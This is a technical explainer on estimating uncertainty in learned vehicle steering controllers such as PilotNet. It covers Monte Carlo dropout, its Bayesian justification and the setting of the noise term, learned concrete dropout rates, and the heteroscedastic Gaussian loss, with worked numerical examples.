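# Monte Carlo dropout and heteroscedastic loss as uncertainty estimates for learned vehicle control

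## What does a learned driving controller put out, and why attach a variance to it?

A learned driving controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into vehicle commands such as a steering angle or a throttle value. Engineers call the design end-to-end when a single network covers the whole path from pixels to command, with no separate modules for finding lane markings or planning a route. Such a network normally outputs one number per command, with no indication of how reliable that number is. Researchers have tried to provide this indication with a variance, a second number that should be larger when the first is less reliable. Two methods can add a variance to the same basic controller with little extra effort. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, with a random set of units switched off each time, and measures how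 much the outputs vary. The heteroscedastic loss is a training objective that teaches the network to predict the size of its own error.

### PilotNet and imitation learning

The standard example of that controller is PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version. While a person drove, the car recorded video from three cameras behind the windshield and, at the same instants, the steering from its internal data bus. The label for each image was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Using 1/r avoids the infinite radius of a straight road, which no network can output, and gives a value that passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. By March 2016 the group had collected about 72 hours of driving. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, and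 once trained it steered from the centre camera alone.

Learning from recorded pairs like these is called imitation learning, and the person or program that supplied the actions is called the expert controller. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the commands of a model predictive controller, a program that replans the next two seconds of motion at every time step. The network used only a camera and wheel-speed sensors worth less than $500, while the controller relied on satellite positioning and inertial sensors worth more than $6,000.

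On a typical trip through Monmouth County, New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the early version averaged about 10 km between human takeovers on a highway, and the best version in 2020 about 500 km. By then PilotNet's output had switched from a steering angle to a trajectory for a separate controller to follow, because the same angle gives different paths on different cars and road surfaces. Uncertainty research has often kept the steering angle, as Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) did in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* when they adapted PilotNet to a driving simulator.

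### One number per image

Even at 500 km between takeovers, the takeovers come, and nothing in the output of the original PilotNet gives notice of them. The reason lies in the training objective. Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for the expert's command and $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

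For a group of nearly identical images, the single output that minimises this sum is the average of their labels. If the expert steered 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees in three such frames, the best output is 2.0 degrees. It is also 2.0 degrees if the expert steered −3, 2 and 7 degrees. The wider scatter in the second case raises the loss during training, but the trained network's output does not reflect it.

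The network also has no way to abstain. When Bojarski and colleagues gave PilotNet a picture of a forest with no road in it, the activations in its first two layers were mostly noise. The last layer computes a turning radius from noise as readily as from a clear view of a lane. Michelmore and colleagues offer a case closer to driving: take a network that has had only highway images in training and show it a dirt track. It will return a steering angle, in the same format and with the same apparent precision as on the highway. (PilotNet itself is the wrong target for this example, since its training data included unpaved roads.)

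Michelmore and colleagues also built a network that treats steering as a choice among 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. The network gives each class a score, but they warn against reading these scores as confidence, because a single pass through an ordinary classifier can give one class a high score on an input far from anything in the training data.

A fuller answer would be a probability distribution over the control output. The usual choice is a Gaussian,

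$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(x)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predictive mean, the centre of the distribution for image $x$, and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the predictive variance, its spread. The square root $\sigma$, the standard deviation, has the same unit as the command, and about 95% of the probability lies within $1.96\sigma$ of the mean. A mean of 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore claims that the expert's angle lies between roughly 2 and 4 degrees. With a standard deviation of 5 the range runs from about −7 to 13, which is close to an admission that the image settles nothing.

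Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, up to a constant, as $(y-f(x))^2/2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is the same for every image, the weights that minimise this expression are the same ones that minimise the squared error. We can therefore read a PilotNet-style network trained on squared error as predicting a Gaussian with the same variance for every input, whether the image shows a highway or a dirt track.

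### Two reasons to be unsure

A variance can be large because the network has had too little to learn from, or because the image doesn't contain the answer. The dirt track is an example of the first kind, epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and could be reduced with more. NVIDIA had this problem while preparing a demonstration for the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show. Its engineers had trained PilotNet on the demonstration course during unusually rainy weather. PilotNet drove worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track. Bojarski and colleagues report that retraining on site with the new light and objects fixed both problems, as more data should when the uncertainty is epistemic.

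When a low sun scatters across the windshield and washes out the edge of the lane, the image no longer shows where the edge is. The expert's commands in such frames vary for reasons that no one could recover from the image, and another thousand frames from the same camera with the same glare would not reduce that variation. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the inputs and labels. It is irreducible only for a fixed set of sensors. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, observe that unlimited sensing would remove it, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about measuring additional features. A second camera with a shaded lens, for example, might reduce the uncertainty caused by glare.

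Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in theory. PilotNet's forerunner DAVE, a radio-controlled robot car half a metre long, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low on the horizon. Such a consistent pull looks more like something the network had failed to learn than like noise, so uncertainty caused by glare may be partly epistemic. Estimation methods can also confuse the two. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that when a model is systematically off, common methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. Erring in this direction is dangerous for a vehicle because it makes unfamiliar roads look merely noisy.

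Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also call for different tools. Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty alone does not identify inputs unlike the training data. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) also states that a network with a Gaussian output, trained in the ordinary way, captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. Estimating the epistemic part requires another method, and one candidate is dropout, which many networks already used to reduce overfitting.

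### Ordinary dropout

That candidate is dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting. A large network with limited data can usually fit its training set almost perfectly under many different settings of its weights. Those settings give different predictions on new inputs, and nearly all of them do worse on new inputs than on the training set, because training has tuned their hidden units to work with one another on the training examples. Dropout counters this by switching off each hidden unit with some probability (one half in the 2012 experiments) every time the network trains on an example, so no unit can rely on a particular other unit being active.

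On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network of this type was 160 errors. Dropout on the hidden units and a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the process as sampling from an exponential number of thinned networks that share weights. Ordinarily, the sampling stops when training ends. At run time all units are active, their outgoing weights are scaled down to compensate (halved if half the units were being dropped), and the network again outputs a single number. Pan and colleagues used dropout this way in their driving network.

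Kendall and Gal write *p* for the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is dropped. Lee and colleagues, when they define their random masks, use *p* for the keep probability, which is one minus the dropout rate. A value of 0.05 therefore means that 5% of units are dropped on average in Kendall and Gal's notation, but 95% in Lee and colleagues' notation.

### Where the expert never drove

On the road, unlike in a recorded test set, each command moves the car and so affects the next image. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how this can compound errors. Suppose a controller picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured on the expert's own images, and runs for $T$ steps. If mistakes had no effect on later images, it would make about $T\epsilon$ of them on average. But a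 mistake can carry the car into a view that the expert never recorded, and in the worst case every later step is a mistake too. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and up to $T$ mistakes may follow, so the expected total can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is as many as 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a controller receives in training and those it receives at run time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists ordinary causes, such as a finite set of demonstrations and an environment in which the same action does not always have the same result.

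Counting right and wrong actions suits discrete choices better than continuous commands such as steering. For the continuous case, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. This holds even when the system damps out disturbances on its own. The theorem describes the worst case in a specially constructed family of problems, so it doesn't predict how a controller will do in an ordinary lane. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

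PilotNet's engineers had devised a similar remedy by hand. They added images shifted and rotated to mimic a car that had strayed, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. In an early trial with only shifted images, a wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. It stayed on the path after the engineers added rotated images.

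Pan and colleagues measured the problem with a one-fifth-scale car that had to lap a dirt track for a minute at 50 commands per second. Networks trained only on the expert's driving, with 6,000 to 12,000 samples, covered between 51% and 69% of the run on average before crashing. In the crash that Pan and colleagues illustrate, the car hit a part of the boundary that the expert's demonstrations had rarely come near. Networks trained on the same amounts of data with DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, completed every run. In DAgger, the learner helps to drive while data are collected, and the expert supplies the correct command for wherever the car ends up. The gap is wide, although the averages rest on three runs per network, and one network trained on only 3,000 of the expert's samples also finished every run by driving more slowly.

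A warning would be most useful when the car encounters situations outside the recorded data. But an error estimate fitted to the expert's images, like the controller itself, has no examples of those situations, which makes a useful variance harder to produce.

### Ranking and size

A useful variance might be higher at risky moments than at safe ones, or it might be the right size, and neither property guarantees the other. The numbers below are invented to show the difference. Controllers A and B make the same steering errors and differ only in the standard deviation they attach.

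| Moment | Typical steering error | Standard deviation from A | Standard deviation from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight highway | 0.5° | 0.05° | 4.3° |
| Marked curve | 1° | 0.1° | 4.3° |
| Low sun | 3° | 0.3° | 4.3° |
| Dirt track | 8° | 0.8° | 4.3° |

Controller A ranks the moments perfectly, but its values are ten times too small. On the dirt track, its 95% interval extends about 1.6 degrees either side of the mean, while the typical error is 8 degrees. Controller B's value matches the root-mean-square error over the four moments but doesn't distinguish between them, so a variance can look about right on average over a whole drive and still be wrong at nearly every moment. A variance is calibrated when its intervals contain the true value as often as they should, so that 95% intervals contain the expert's angle 95% of the time.

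Some tests detect only one of the two faults. Michelmore and colleagues marked 200 predicted steering angles by hand as safe or unsafe, then varied a threshold on the uncertainty and plotted how many unsafe angles it caught against how many false alarms it raised. The curve depends only on how the uncertainties rank the predictions, so it would be identical if every uncertainty were a hundred times larger.

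For some safety uses, that is enough. Lee and colleagues return control to the expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, which they learn from experience rather than set in advance. If every variance were ten times too large, a threshold ten times higher would trigger the same handovers. Controller A would work well here, while controller B would hand over always or never. The scale does have to stay the same, because a threshold learned on one road is of little use on another where all the variances have shifted.

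Other uses depend on the actual size of the variance. A rule that picks the highest speed at which a 95% steering error still keeps the car in its lane works only if the 95% figure is accurate. Combining the network's angle with a second estimate, such as one from a map, also requires an accurate variance, because the usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Controller A's standard deviation is ten times too small, so its angle would get a hundred times the weight it should on both the dirt track and the highway.

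## How does Monte Carlo dropout produce a mean and a variance?

Monte Carlo dropout passes the same image through the network repeatedly with dropout still on and uses the scatter of the outputs as the variance. Researchers had already averaged such passes to improve predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, named the method and argued for reading the scatter as epistemic uncertainty.

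The procedure for one image $x$ is short:

1. Draw a fresh random mask for every dropout layer. The mask keeps each unit with probability $p$ and sets the others to zero.
2. Pass the image through the thinned network and record the output.
3. Repeat with new masks until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Take the mean and the variance of the $T$ outputs.

Write $\omega_t$ for the weights that remain under mask number $t$. Then

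$$\mu_{MC}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x;\omega_t), \qquad \sigma^2_{MC}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x;\omega_t)^2 - \mu_{MC}(x)^2 .$$

If five passes return 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 degrees, the mean is 2.0 degrees, the variance is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.24 degrees. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) describes a method that runs only five passes, during training and not on the road.

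The method works on any network trained with dropout, with no change to the weights. The mean of the passes with dropout on can differ from the same network's output with dropout off, because the layers are nonlinear. In Michelmore and colleagues' steering network, the mean had a root-mean-square error of 0.1107, against 0.1211 for a single pass without dropout.

### An example with three contributions

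The last layer of a steering network multiplies each incoming unit by a weight and adds up the resulting contributions. Suppose there are three contributions, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and dropout applies only to them. Each is kept with probability 0.9, and the software divides the kept ones by 0.9 so that the average output is the same as it would be without dropout. Since each contribution is either kept or dropped, there are eight possible combinations, called masks.

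| Contributions kept | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.444 | 0.729 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.222 | 0.081 |
| −0.1 and 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.009 |
| −0.1 | −0.111 | 0.009 |
| None | 0 | 0.001 |

Weighted by these probabilities, the outputs have a mean of 0.4, which is the plain sum of the contributions, and a variance of about 0.0156. There is a shorter route to the same variance. A mask entry that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, and dividing the entry by $p$ turns this into $(1-p)/p$. For contributions $a_1, a_2, a_3$,

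$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i a_i^2 = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times(0.09+0.01+0.04) \approx 0.0156,$$

a standard deviation of 0.125. With a keep probability of 0.5 the factor in front is 1, and the variance is 0.14. That is nine times as large, for the same image, the same weights and the same mean. Whoever chooses the dropout rate therefore chooses the scale of the variance, and can do so without looking at a single steering error.

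The factor of nine holds only while the weights stay put. Dropout training penalises this same variance: averaged over the masks, the squared error on an image with label $y$ is

$$\Bigl(y-\sum_i a_i\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i a_i^2 .$$

The extra term favours many small contributions over a few large ones, more strongly at a keep probability of 0.5 than at 0.9. Retraining the network at 0.5 would probably undo part of the increase, but the formula doesn't ensure that it undoes the right amount.

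At a fixed dropout rate, the variance is larger for images whose contributions are larger in magnitude. The values 3.0, −2.8 and 0.2 also add up to 0.4, but at a keep probability of 0.9 they give a variance of about 1.9, because dropping either of the two large values moves the sum far from 0.4. The formula has no term for how many similar images the network saw in training. Training data can affect the variance only through the weights and activations, so calling the variance epistemic uncertainty requires a justification beyond the formula itself.

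### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian treatment keeps all the settings of the weights that fit the driving data, instead of a single one, and counts each according to its plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, a distribution over weights before any data, and arrives at the posterior, the distribution after the training images $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega).$$

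If one could sample networks from the posterior and run each on the same image, the variance of their outputs would be the epistemic variance.

Gal and Ghahramani assume that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with the same variance $1/\tau$ for every input, where $\tau$ is the precision. They also give the weights a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the length scale. A short length scale allows large weights, so the steering angle can change quickly between similar images.

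Gal and Ghahramani's original derivation starts with a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and approximates it with a finite number of hidden units. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), they restated the argument directly in terms of the network's weights, because a network with convolutions need not correspond to any Gaussian process. The weight-based version is the one that applies to camera-based steering.

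Computing the posterior exactly would require an integral over every weight, which for PilotNet means about 250,000 dimensions. The usual way out is variational inference: choose a simpler family of distributions and find the member closest to the posterior. The family here is

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i),$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix of learned weights in layer $i$ and each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with keep probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. A zero removes all the weights that lead out of one unit. Drawing from this distribution, called $q(\omega)$, is therefore the same act as applying a dropout mask. This is a strong restriction. Every network that $q$ can produce is a thinned copy of one trained network, the masks are independent of one another, and someone has fixed the keep probability in advance.

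"Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree. Up to a constant that does not depend on the weights,

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega\mid X,Y)\bigr) = -\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr) + \text{const}.$$

The integral measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. With Gaussian noise, each image adds $\tau/2$ times its squared error, averaged over all possible masks. There are too many masks to run them all, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the average with the squared error under one random mask per image, as dropout training does at every step. This estimate is noisy but right on average.

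The KL term on the right keeps $q$ near the prior. Taken literally, it is infinite, because $q$ puts its probability on isolated points while the prior is spread over a continuous range. Gal and Ghahramani therefore widen each point into a very narrow Gaussian and approximate the divergence for layers with many units. This gives $\tfrac{1}{2}p_i l^2\|M_i\|^2$ for each layer, a similar term for the biases, and a large quantity that depends only on the chosen width. That quantity grows without limit as the width shrinks, so they fix the width at a tiny value ($10^{-33}$ in their example). The quantity is then a constant that does not affect which weights are best, so they drop it.

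Adding the two terms and dividing by $\tau N$, with $N$ the number of training examples and the biases left out, gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(y_n - f(x_n;\omega_n)\bigr)^2 + \sum_i \frac{p_i l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M_i\|^2 .$$

This is the ordinary objective for a network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. An engineer who trains a steering network with this objective also fits $q$ to the posterior, even without intending to.

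The match requires dropout before every weight layer, weight decay proportional to each layer's keep probability, and an optimiser that gets close to the minimum. Driving networks often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Even when a network meets all three, the best approximation from a narrow family of distributions can still be far from the true posterior. For example, *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that away from the data, dropout's variance stayed roughly constant while a Gaussian process's variance rose.

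Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration was more encouraging, though it too shows the problem of scale. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them far beyond the last measurement. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still senseless but had a wide uncertainty band. That network used rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. For a similar network with hyperbolic tangent units, Gal and Ghahramani drew the band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

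### The constant noise term

The scatter of the passes covers only disagreement between thinned networks. Since the model also assumes noise in the labels, Gal and Ghahramani add its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \sigma^2_{MC}(x).$$

The added term accounts only crudely for aleatoric uncertainty, because it has the same value in glare as in clear weather. Some later work omits it. For example, *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) uses only the scatter of the sampled predictions to estimate uncertainty in the steering network of a Toyota Prius.

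The value of $\tau$ comes from the training objective. If $\lambda$ is the weight decay that the engineer used, setting it equal to the coefficient of $\|M_i\|^2$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2\tau N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda},$$

with $p$ the keep probability. The 2 belongs there when the loss contains half the squared error. For a plain mean squared error it disappears.

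This formula calculates the noise level that would justify the chosen weight decay under the chosen prior, without using any measurement of noise. The result is trustworthy only if both choices were right. Doubling $N$ while keeping $\lambda$ fixed doubles $1/\tau$, even if the driving data are no noisier. Because the length scale is squared, a guess ten times too small makes the noise variance a hundred times too large.

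The resulting noise variance can be far off, as it is for Michelmore and colleagues' steering network. They used a length scale of 0.01, a weight decay of $10^{-6}$ and a dropout rate of 0.05, and they report $\tau = 0.00328$, which gives a noise variance of $1/\tau$, or about 305. The network's root-mean-square error was 0.1107, so its mean squared error was about 0.0123, about 25,000 times smaller than that noise variance.

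A mismatch of units would not fully explain this. The variance of 305 is in squared steering units, so the standard deviation is about 17.5. Michelmore and colleagues give no unit for their error, but their simulator accepts only angles from −25 to +25 degrees. If everything is in degrees, a 95% interval extends about 34 degrees to each side, which makes it wider than the whole steering range. If the network's outputs are fractions of the largest angle, from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 17.5 is even less plausible. The most favourable reading is that the noise is in degrees and the error is a fraction of 25 degrees. The error is then 2.8 degrees, and the noise variance is still about 40 times the squared error.

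The arithmetic behind the published value is also unclear. Michelmore and colleagues trained on 80% of 24,496 images, or about 19,597. With a keep probability of 0.95, their formula gives

$$\tau = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01^2}{2 \times 19{,}597 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.0024,$$

not 0.00328. Leaving out the 2, since they trained on mean squared error, gives 0.0048, and counting the mirrored copy they made of each image would halve either figure. None of these is the published value, and all of them leave $1/\tau$ in the hundreds.

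The most likely cause is the length scale. To bring the noise variance down to the squared error, $\tau$ would have to be about 82, if both are in the same unit. With the other settings unchanged, that means a length scale near 1.8 instead of 0.01. Michelmore and colleagues say they chose 0.01 by searching for the highest accuracy. But once the weight decay is fixed, the length scale doesn't affect the predicted angle, so it can't be chosen by accuracy. It can be chosen by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to the true angles, because this falls when the noise variance is either too large or too small for the errors.

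Adding the same constant to every variance leaves their order unchanged, so Michelmore and colleagues' test on hand-marked angles would give the same result for any $\tau$. But a large constant shrinks the relative differences between variances. The two variances in the three-contribution example, 0.0156 and 0.14, differ ninefold. Adding 305 to each gives 305.0156 and 305.14, which differ by only 0.04%. A rule that sets speed from the width of the interval would then give almost the same speed everywhere.

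### Which units to drop

In computer vision, engineers usually apply dropout only to the last few dense (fully connected) layers, which often hold most of the parameters. For Monte Carlo dropout, this means treating the weights of those layers as uncertain and all earlier weights as known. If the earlier layers turn a dirt track into features that look like a highway's, dropout in the last layers cannot reveal the mistake, because every pass starts from the same features.

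Gal and Ghahramani also placed dropout after every convolution layer. Most researchers had avoided this because networks with dropout there had done badly in tests. Gal and Ghahramani traced the problem to the scaled-down weights that ordinary dropout uses at run time, and removed it by averaging many random passes.

Driving networks differ in where they apply dropout and at what rate. Michelmore and colleagues put dropout after every layer except the first and the last, at a rate of 0.05. Amini and colleagues put it after every layer, with keep probabilities of 0.9 in the convolution layers and 0.5 in the dense layers. The factor $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the keep probability, is about 0.05 for Michelmore and colleagues' network and 1 for Amini and colleagues' dense layers, which is 19 times larger even before accounting for the weights. Amini and colleagues also predict the inverse of the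 turning radius instead of an angle. Because of these differences, a variance from one network can't be used to judge what counts as high in the other.

Amini and colleagues also used spatial dropout, which deletes whole feature maps instead of scattered units. A feature map is the grid of responses that one small convolution filter produces as it slides across the image. Neighbouring responses are often strongly correlated, so deleting scattered ones removes little information. Spatial dropout draws one random value per map to decide whether to delete it. Amini and colleagues point out that this is ordinary dropout with the constraint that all units in a map share the same mask value, and they conclude that the variance is still a valid estimate of model uncertainty. They preferred spatial dropout to ordinary dropout after comparing the two on recorded driving.

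Dropping all positions in a feature map together can greatly increase the variance. Suppose the contribution of 0.3 in the earlier example is the sum of 100 positions in one feature map, each worth 0.003, with a keep probability of 0.9. If the positions drop out independently, they add $100\times0.003^2/9 = 0.0001$ to the variance. If they drop out together, they add $0.3^2/9 = 0.01$, a hundred times as much, because independent deletions largely average out. Networks adapt to the kind of dropout they are trained with, so the measured difference may be much smaller.

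Spatial dropout arguably fits the Bayesian argument better than element-wise dropout does. Under element-wise dropout, a filter can be active at one position and missing at the next, so the pass doesn't correspond to any single set of weights. Spatial dropout deletes the filter's whole feature map, which switches the filter off everywhere, as a draw of new weights would.

### Learning the dropout rate

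The direct way to set the dropout rates is to train a network for each combination of candidate rates and keep the one with the best validation likelihood. With five candidate rates for each of nine layers, that requires almost two million networks. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) made each layer's rate learnable by gradient descent along with the weights. They argue that with fixed rates, a network can reduce its epistemic variance only by shrinking its weights, but it also needs those weights to fit the data.

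Ordinary dropout training omits a term that is constant as long as the rate is fixed. With $r$ for the dropout rate (Gal and colleagues write $p$ for it) and $K$ for the number of units subject to dropout, the divergence from the prior for one layer is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r).$$

$H(r)$ is the entropy of the mask, which is largest at $r = 0.5$ and matters once the rate is no longer fixed. Fitting the data favours a lower rate, because masks add error, while the entropy term favours a rate near 0.5. The entropy's share of the objective shrinks as the training set grows, so more data should lower the rate. Wider layers should raise it. This behaviour is appropriate for a quantity that controls epistemic uncertainty.

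One obstacle remains. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, and a jump from one to the other has no useful derivative with respect to $r$. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution, which gave the method its name:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Bigl(\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr)\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid squeezes any number into that range, and the network multiplies the unit by $1-\tilde z$. The temperature $t$ is 0.1 in their code. For a rate of 0.1, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a $\tilde z$ of practically zero and the unit stays. A draw of 0.95 gives 0.999 and the unit all but vanishes. The switch happens around $u = 0.9$, so the unit drops out about 10% of the time, and a small change in $r$ moves the switching point smoothly.

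The learned dropout rates behaved as the theory predicts on artificial data consisting of points scattered around a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. The rates stayed near 0.5 in all layers with 10 points, but settled between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell. In a large network that labels each pixel of a road scene, starting rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final values.

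*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) uses a network to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. All 25 of the network's dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. Bands of two standard deviations contained the true displacement at every time step of the five test crashes. About 95% would be expected, so the bands were, if anything, too wide. The weight on the entropy term was set by hand to 0.001, although Chavare calls the estimates free of hyperparameters.

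Even when the dropout rates are learned, $\tau$ must still be set. On a data set of 768 energy records, Gal and colleagues' method at first had an average log-likelihood of −2.30, worse than the −1.48 of dropout with hand-tuned rates. Fitting $\tau$ to convergence in a last step raised the method's log-likelihood to −0.84 and left its root-mean-square error at 0.46.

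## How does a network learn to predict the size of its own error?

The heteroscedastic loss replaces the constant noise variance $1/\tau$ with a variance that the network predicts for each image. "Heteroscedastic" means that the variance changes with the input. The network predicts the variance with a second output, and training adjusts both outputs together. Nix and Weigend proposed training networks this way in 1994, in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution*. In 2017, Kendall and Gal applied the loss to deep image networks and combined it with Monte Carlo dropout.

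### From the Gaussian to the loss

The two outputs are the predictive mean $\mu(x)$ and the predictive variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and a good prediction gives the expert's command $y$ a high density. If the errors on different images are independent, the density of the whole training set is the product of the densities for the single images. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each image then contributes

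$$-\log p(y\mid x) = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The last term is a constant and doesn't affect training. With $r = y-\mu(x)$ for the residual, what remains is the heteroscedastic loss:

$$L = \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 .$$

With only the first term, the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance for every image. The second term penalizes this because it grows with the variance.

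### Why networks predict the logarithm

The second output needs only one more unit in the last layer, which shares all the earlier layers with the steering output. An ordinary output unit can produce any number, including a negative one, but a variance must be positive. Kendall and Gal therefore treat the second output as the log variance, $s = \log\sigma^2$, which gives

$$L = \frac{1}{2}e^{-s}r^2 + \frac{1}{2}s .$$

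An output of $s = 0$ means a standard deviation of 1, and $s = -3.2$ means one of about 0.2. Predicting $s$ also avoids dividing by a variance too close to zero. *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used this form for networks that steer a one-fifth-scale car. The training data came from 100 laps of an oval track driven by an optimal controller. Other networks output the variance itself and use the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, to keep it positive.

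### One residual and three variances

Suppose the predicted command is 0.2 away from the expert's. The loss then depends on the standard deviation that the network attached to it.

| Predicted standard deviation | $r^2/2\sigma^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.00 | −3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | −1.61 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.69 | −0.61 |

The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the residual, and it rises more when the standard deviation is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. For a residual of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.05 (four times too small) raises the loss by 6.11 above its minimum, while one of 0.8 (four times too large) raises it by only 0.92. The loss can be negative because a narrow Gaussian can have a density above 1.

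The derivative with respect to $s$ has the same asymmetry:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For an error of 0.2, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log variance is −7.5 at a predicted standard deviation of 0.05, zero at 0.2 and 0.42 at 0.5. The derivative never exceeds one half, however large the variance becomes, but it falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. A single large error with a small predicted variance can therefore change the weights a great deal.

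### No labels for uncertainty

At run time the residual is unknown, so the network can't simply copy it into the second output. It can only learn how large residuals usually are for images of a certain kind. For many nearly identical images, the average loss is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2, \qquad \text{with derivative} \quad \frac{\sigma^2-\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{2\sigma^4}$$

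with respect to $\sigma^2$. The derivative is zero at $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[r^2]$, so the best variance is the expected squared residual.

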